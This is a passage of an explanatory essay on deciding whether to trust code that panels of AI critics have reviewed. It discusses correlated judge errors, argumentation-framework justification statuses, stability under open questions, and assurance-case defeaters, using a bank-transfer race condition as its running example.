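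In one experiment, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Selecting answers by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge, and reduced how much the scores overstated answer quality. But about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems on a typical attempt, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems.

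### Finding critics and checks that fail differently

Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's test. Models from the same developer had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, a committee of models from five developers did reduce self-preference but did not eliminate it.

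Choosing critics by measured overlap is more promising. Li and colleagues started with panels of their five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two models in each. The best replacements raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measured variety by 25% to 56%, even though the added models ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

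Low correlation is useful only if a critic is reasonably accurate. Miyaguchi and Johnston found that judges based on a small Llama model agreed much less with the six leading models and agreed little with one another, so they may have been mostly guessing. Kohli's models all answered the same question under the same instructions. Critics with different assignments, such as the specialised skeptics in *Tree-of-Concerns*, may be less likely to miss the same problems.

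Human reviewers raise more distinct objections than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, three AI reviewers covered most of the parts of a paper that three human reviewers criticised, but made only about half of the humans' specific criticisms. A person who reads the output independently could therefore supply attacking arguments that a panel of models lacks. Much of that benefit is lost if the person asks a similar model what to look for.

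Tools are better still for claims they can test. In the OpenSSL case, a single test showed that a flaw more than 80 AI agents had agreed on didn't exist. The result of a program that sends two £80 withdrawals at once doesn't depend on how anyone reads the code. But if a model writes the test and wrongly assumes that the second request always waits, the test will include the same mistake. Many outputs can't be tested this way. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures of quality with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. When they compared two learned measures, the correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

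The direct test outlined earlier, which seeds working programs with known faults, also shows how often all the critics miss the same fault. Evaluators should record the share of faults that no critic reports, because averages and pairwise correlations can hide it. If every critic misses the same 5 of 100 seeded faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of shared misses is 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if every seeded fault is caught by at least one critic, a true rate of 3% remains plausible.

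The faults in the test set have to resemble those that the judged model makes. A deleted line may be easy to spot, while a misunderstanding of the task can produce tidy code that looks correct to a critic with the same misunderstanding. The developer should therefore include real failures by the judged model that tests or users have exposed. The set should also include unmodified working programs. If several critics raise the same objection to one of these programs and no critic rebuts it, they share a misconception. For each fault that passes review, the developer can check whether any critic reported it. If one did, the mistake came later, either in labelling the attacks or in accepting a false reply, and a different panel of critics would not fix it.

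## What status a surviving conclusion can be given

In the graph B → A → O, every semantics accepts the claim that the bank-transfer function is safe. The developer still has to decide what to tell other people. "The function is safe" is much stronger than "no known objection stands", which is stronger than "nobody has objected". Philosophers and computer scientists have defined several statuses for conclusions that help distinguish such statements.

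### Justified so far, warranted in the limit

Pollock calls a conclusion justified if it is undefeated given the reasoning done so far. He calls it warranted if it would still be undefeated after all possible reasoning from the same information.

Suppose the critics have read all the source code, but none has connected the two lines that together show the lock is released early. O is then justified but not warranted, because more thought about the same code would defeat it. If a configuration file that no critic received puts the service on two servers, O could be warranted and still be false. More thinking time protects a developer only against errors of reasoning, and finding the configuration file requires a search for new information.

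A sophisticated reasoner cannot wait for warrant before affirming a conclusion P, because it would first have to establish that logic alone does not prove not-P. Church's theorem implies that no procedure can confirm this in every case where it is true, so the reasoner would wait forever on some warranted conclusions. A reasoner that does not wait will sometimes have to retract a conclusion. Pollock accepts this, and built his automated reasoner OSCAR to act on its current beliefs, because the reasoning never finishes and decisions cannot be postponed indefinitely.

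A program can finish computing the labels of a small attack graph, but critics can always add arguments by writing another objection.

### Three statuses and six

Prakken sorts the arguments in a fixed graph into three groups. Under the grounded semantics, an argument is justified if it belongs to the grounded extension, overruled if a member of that extension defeats it, and defensible otherwise. Under the preferred semantics, it is justified if it belongs to every preferred extension, overruled if it belongs to none, and defensible if it belongs to only some.

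The two versions can assign different statuses to arguments in the same graph. In the dispute over incompatible faults, D₁ (the code releases the lock too early) and D₂ (it never releases the lock) attack each other, and both attack O, which attacks R, the argument for delaying the release. The grounded version classifies all four arguments as defensible, while the preferred version classifies O as overruled and R as justified.

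"Overruled" can also be misleading. When three critics in a ring each accuse the next of misreading the code, the only preferred extension is empty. All three therefore count as overruled under the preferred version, although no accepted argument attacks any of them.

*A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments* (Wu and Caminada, 2010) distinguishes such cases by collecting every label that an argument receives across all complete labellings. The three labels, "in", "out" and "undecided", give eight possible sets, but only six can occur, and these are the six justification statuses. The empty set is impossible because every graph has a complete labelling. The set containing just "in" and "out" is impossible because, if an argument is "in" under one complete labelling and "out" under another, the grounded labelling, which is also complete, labels it "undecided".

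| Labels received | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In | Strong accept | O in B → A → O |
| In, undecided | Weak accept | R in the dispute between D₁ and D₂ |
| In, out, undecided | Undetermined borderline | O when B and C attack each other |
| Undecided | Determined borderline | O when its only attacker belongs to a ring of three critics |
| Out, undecided | Weak reject | O in the dispute between D₁ and D₂ |
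| Out | Strong reject | O in C → B → A → O |

A program can find an argument's status without listing the labellings. It first checks whether the argument belongs to the grounded extension (strong accept) or whether that extension attacks it (strong reject). If neither holds, it checks whether any admissible set contains the argument and whether any attacks it. The four combinations of answers correspond to the four remaining statuses.

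The two borderline statuses call for different responses. When B and C attack each other, someone can settle O's status by reading the calling code. When three critics attack one another in a ring, no coherent position accepts or rejects O. No single question would settle its status, so the developer needs clearer wording or a new argument.

In both cases, the developer should keep the undecided arguments in the graph. Pollock distinguishes outright defeat, after which an argument can no longer affect others, from provisional defeat, after which it still can. B and C are only provisionally defeated. If the developer deleted B because it was not accepted, C would be accepted and O would be rejected. If the developer deleted C for the same reason, O would be accepted.

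Wu and Caminada rank weak accept above undetermined borderline. Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, treats the two as incomparable. For example, if one argument is "in", "in" and "out" across three labellings, and another is "undecided", "in" and "undecided", the first argument does better in the first labelling and worse in the third. Wu and Caminada's ranking seems preferable for deciding whether to release code, because a coherent case against the code matters more than an additional case for it.

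Wu and Caminada leave it to the user to decide which status is good enough, an attitude they sum up as "we report, you decide". Weak acceptance might do for choosing between the ice rink and the cinema, but sending someone to prison may require strong acceptance.

When they extend their scheme from arguments to statements, a statement takes the best label of any argument for it, and a statement with no arguments is labelled out. The drawback is that "The function leaks memory" would have the same status whether critics had refuted it or never considered it. Odekerken and colleagues give statements with no arguments a separate status, "unsatisfiable". Developers should keep that distinction, because a refuted objection shows that someone looked for the fault.

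### Questions that are still open

All these statuses treat the graph's arguments and attacks as settled. An incomplete argumentation framework also contains arguments and attacks that may not be real, and each way of settling the uncertain ones is called a completion. Possible acceptance means acceptance in at least one completion, and necessary acceptance means acceptance in every completion. Both terms were introduced earlier for uncertain attacks, but they also apply to facts that nobody has checked yet.

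Suppose the graph contains O, A and B, and two questions are open. If the calling code releases the lock early, C attacks B. If the database refuses writes based on an outdated balance, a new argument V attacks A.

| Lock released early? | Database refuses outdated writes? | Status of O |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accepted |
| No | Yes | Accepted |
| Yes | No | Rejected |
| Yes | Yes | Accepted |

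O is possibly but not necessarily accepted. If the developer checks the database first and finds that it refuses such writes, O is accepted whatever happens to the lock. Its status is then stable, meaning no answer to the remaining questions can change it, so the developer can stop checking.

Work by Odekerken and colleagues on stability, which Prakken describes, was motivated by crime investigation. They list the facts that investigators could still obtain and test whether any combination of them would change a conclusion. If none would, there is no point in searching further. The test can take a lot of computation, because under the grounded semantics it is coNP-complete even when all the attacks are certain. For small disputes, though, a program can try every combination.

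A bigger concern is that the list of open questions may be incomplete. In an earlier example, running the service on two servers defeated both the lock and the database check. If nobody lists the number of servers as an open question, a program can report that O is stable when one more fact would overturn it.

Prakken also objects that incomplete frameworks treat uncertain arguments and attacks as independent, when they often aren't. Suppose a single setting turns on both the early release and the database check. The third row of the table then can't occur, and O is accepted in every remaining row. A program that ignores this connection will report that O's status is still open. This mistake is a cautious one, since including impossible cases can make a stable status look open but never the reverse.

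### How an accepted argument could fall

Two arguments can both be accepted even if one is much easier to overturn than the other. Prakken's measure of dialectical strength is meant to capture this difference. He notes that many decision-makers give as few reasons as possible for a decision, to reduce the chance of a successful appeal.

He defines the measure through a game in which two players take turns adding arguments from a fixed set of possible ones. The opponent has to lower the status of the disputed argument, the proponent has to restore it, and a player who fails loses. A defeat point is a smallest set of places in the existing arguments where the opponent can begin a winning attack. Of two arguments with the same current status, the one with fewer defeat points is stronger.

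In B → A → O, suppose Critic 2's reply, B, rests on a reading of the code. The opponent can then try to defeat O either by attacking it directly or by attacking B, which would revive A. If B rests instead on a proof that nobody can attack, only the direct attack is left. The grounded semantics gives O the same label in both cases.

Prakken does not count how many attackers an argument has, because that would reward people for obstructing a discussion with nonsensical objections. This is a sensible choice for AI critics, which can easily produce hundreds of objections. It also means that an argument that has been attacked and then defended can be stronger than one that has never been attacked, if the latter has more weak points.

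However, counting defeat points can penalise a second line of defence. Suppose the database check V also answers A, so the opponent has to defeat both B and V to revive A. If B and V each have two weak points, there are four ways to choose one from each, compared with two when B was the only defence. O now has more defeat points and counts as weaker, although it is harder to overturn. The list of defeat points is more useful to a developer than their number, because it shows what to check.

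The statuses differ in what they require a developer to know about arguments that nobody has made yet.

| Status | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Justified in Pollock's sense, Prakken's three statuses, Wu and Caminada's six | Nothing |
| Necessary acceptance and stability | Every fact or argument that could still be added |
| Dialectical strength | Which arguments an opponent could make, which additions are allowed, and how long the game lasts |
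| Warrant | The result of all possible reasoning from the present information |

For AI critiques, only the status in the first row can be given without assumptions. Stability becomes practical when the developer can list the open questions, and it holds only for those listed.

### From "O survives" to "O may be relied on"

To rely on O, a developer needs more than its label. Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

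1. O survives in the graph under the chosen semantics.
2. The attacks in the graph are correct.
3. Critics have raised the important objections.
4. The sources of the arguments are independent.
5. The semantics suits the stakes.

Therefore, O may be relied on.

This inference is defeasible. Showing that the critics shared a blind spot undercuts it, in Pollock's sense, but gives no reason to think the function is unsafe.

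A solver can establish that O survives. Checking that the attacks are correct is harder, but the developer doesn't have to check all of them. In B → A → O, accepting O depends on B really answering A and on nobody having overlooked an attack on B. A false arrow with no path to O doesn't affect the grounded verdict on O.

The assumption that critics are independent fails more often than the size of a panel suggests. Kohli's nine models, for example, were equivalent to about two independent votes. The assumption also fails if O survives only because of the judged model's own replies. Recomputing the verdict without those replies will show whether this is the case. Independence matters much less when there is direct evidence, such as results from a program that has tried every order in which two requests can run.

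The choice of semantics depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Pollock compares two agents whose evidence is tied. One is choosing between two picnic sites and can pick at random, because either picnic is better than none. The other is diagnosing a patient who might have either of two diseases, and the wrong treatment could do more harm than no treatment. Pollock concludes that both agents should record the tie and decide what to do in a separate step. An agent that broke the tie when forming its beliefs could no longer tell the two situations apart.

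A developer who records O simply as "true" loses information in the same way. Pollock's example is a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If the ticket costs a dollar and the prize is a billion dollars, it is worth buying, but someone who believed outright that it would lose would have no reason to buy it. Suppose a fault in the bank-transfer function would cost £200,000, and a thorough check that would find it costs £1,000. Skipping the check makes sense only if the chance of a fault is below 0.5%. Even strong acceptance does not tell the developer what that chance is, because a semantics contains no information about how often its verdicts are wrong.

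The remaining premise, that critics have raised the important objections, is the hardest to establish because the evidence for it is largely that nobody has raised any others.

### Silence and checked objections

A claim of safety covers every case, so an objection needs only one counterexample. Pollock gives the example of swans, where seeing any number of white ones doesn't rule out a black one, but a single black one refutes the claim that all swans are white. Likewise, one pair of withdrawals that overdraws the account refutes O, but O remains open to doubt even after a thousand pairs that don't.

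This suggests that an objection supports rejection better than silence supports acceptance. But AI critics sometimes raise false objections. Suppose half of all functions are safe, and when a function is faulty, the critics report the fault 80% of the time and otherwise say nothing. Suppose also that a check confirms 90% of true objections and 5% of false ones. The table shows what the developer can infer from each outcome.

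| Outcome | Critics object to 20% of safe functions | Critics object to 60% of safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | 80% likely to be safe | 67% likely to be safe |
| Unchecked objection | 80% likely to be faulty | 57% likely to be faulty |
| Confirmed objection | 99% likely to be faulty | 96% likely to be faulty |

An unchecked objection is no better evidence than silence in the first case, and it is worse in the second. Given the false rejections in *RTLReviewBench*, the second case may be more realistic for some critics. An objection is more useful than silence when the developer checks it, because it names something specific to look for.

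The check also has to cover the whole objection. Reading the function confirms Critic 1's observation that it takes no lock, but not that two requests can overlap. A test that sends two £80 withdrawals at once would confirm the overlap if it runs under the same conditions as the real service.

When critics find no problems, that is stronger evidence if the developer can show what they checked. Prakken suggests that an argument might count as stronger the more attacks it has survived, or the more critical questions people have asked and answered about it. Unlike his measure based on defeat points, this one needs no list of possible future arguments. A developer could ask the four critics specifically about locks, database writes, retries and the number of servers, and record each answer. A critic could still inflate this record with easy questions, so someone has to judge whether the questions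 were worth asking.

### Recorded doubts in safety assurance

Engineers of safety-critical systems already keep records of this kind in assurance cases, which are structured sets of claims, arguments and evidence that a system will work as intended in a particular environment. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) warn that engineers who look only for support for a claim risk confirmation bias, and cite the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example. Some engineers therefore add doubts about a claim, called defeaters, to the assurance case. One claim in the *CoDefeater* study is that a small drone has enough charge to complete its mission, and its defeater reads, "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate."

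The doubt in the drone example is only that the monitor might be inaccurate. If a developer entered every such doubt in the argument graph as an ordinary attack, each unanswered one would defeat the claim it targets, and hardly any claim would be accepted. The doubt fits better as an uncertain argument in an incomplete framework. The claim about the battery is then possibly accepted, and it becomes necessarily accepted only if calibration records or other evidence rule out the doubt and no other open doubt could defeat the claim.

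Recording doubts helps only with the ones someone has thought of. Gohar and colleagues cite Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's criterion of indefeasibility, which requires a thorough search for defeaters. To see whether a language model could help, Gohar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two assurance cases and asked for all the defeaters it could find. One case, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 known defeaters, covered the drone's battery.

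The model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in each case and partly matched more than a third. The 17 it missed tended to be doubts about an assumption that the claim left unstated. For example, one claim at CERN concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. Human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal at a similar frequency could be mistaken for it, but the model did not question the choice of signal.

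GPT-3.5 also suggested five plausible defeaters for the drone that the analysts had overlooked, including one in which the drone uses extra power to dodge interference such as attacks by birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched. Gohar and colleagues do not report what share of the suggestions were useful, so the results are better evidence of how many real doubts the model found than of how many false ones an analyst would have to sort through. GPT-3.5 is also very old by current standards, and newer models may produce objections to assumptions more readily.

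Missed defeaters are a particular concern for anyone who treats a lack of objections as support for a conclusion. For example, the claim that the bank-transfer function is safe assumes that all requests use the same copy of the balance. A critic that accepts this assumption will examine the locks but won't check whether the servers keep separate copies. Developers can reduce this risk by listing the assumptions behind O and asking critics to challenge each one separately.

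### What a developer may say and do

The table applies the six statuses to code that moves money. It splits strong acceptance and strong rejection by whether anyone has tested the premises or the objection, because the labels don't show this. For a draft email, a developer might reasonably accept any conclusion with a status of weak acceptance or higher without further checks.

Acceptance is provisional in every row, so the developer should record what would reopen the question, starting with the defeat points, the open doubts, and any change to the code or the service it runs on.

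| Status of O | What the developer may assert | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong accept, and the premises have passed their tests | "No known objection stands, and these are the points we checked." | Accept provisionally |
| Strong accept, but nobody has tested the premises | "Nobody has raised an objection that stands." | Withhold until outside critics have reviewed the output |
| Weak accept | "Some coherent positions support this and none rejects it, but a dispute is unresolved." | Send the dispute to a person |
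| Undetermined borderline | "The answer depends on a disputed point." | Send that point to a person, or test it |
| Determined borderline | "The critiques support no coherent verdict." | Withhold, and ask for clearer or further critiques |
| Weak reject | "No coherent position supports this, but the case against it is unresolved." | Withhold, and send the conflicting objections to a person |
| Strong reject, but nobody has checked the objection | "An objection stands unanswered." | Withhold until someone has checked it |
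| Strong reject, and a check has confirmed the objection | "The output has this fault." | Reject |
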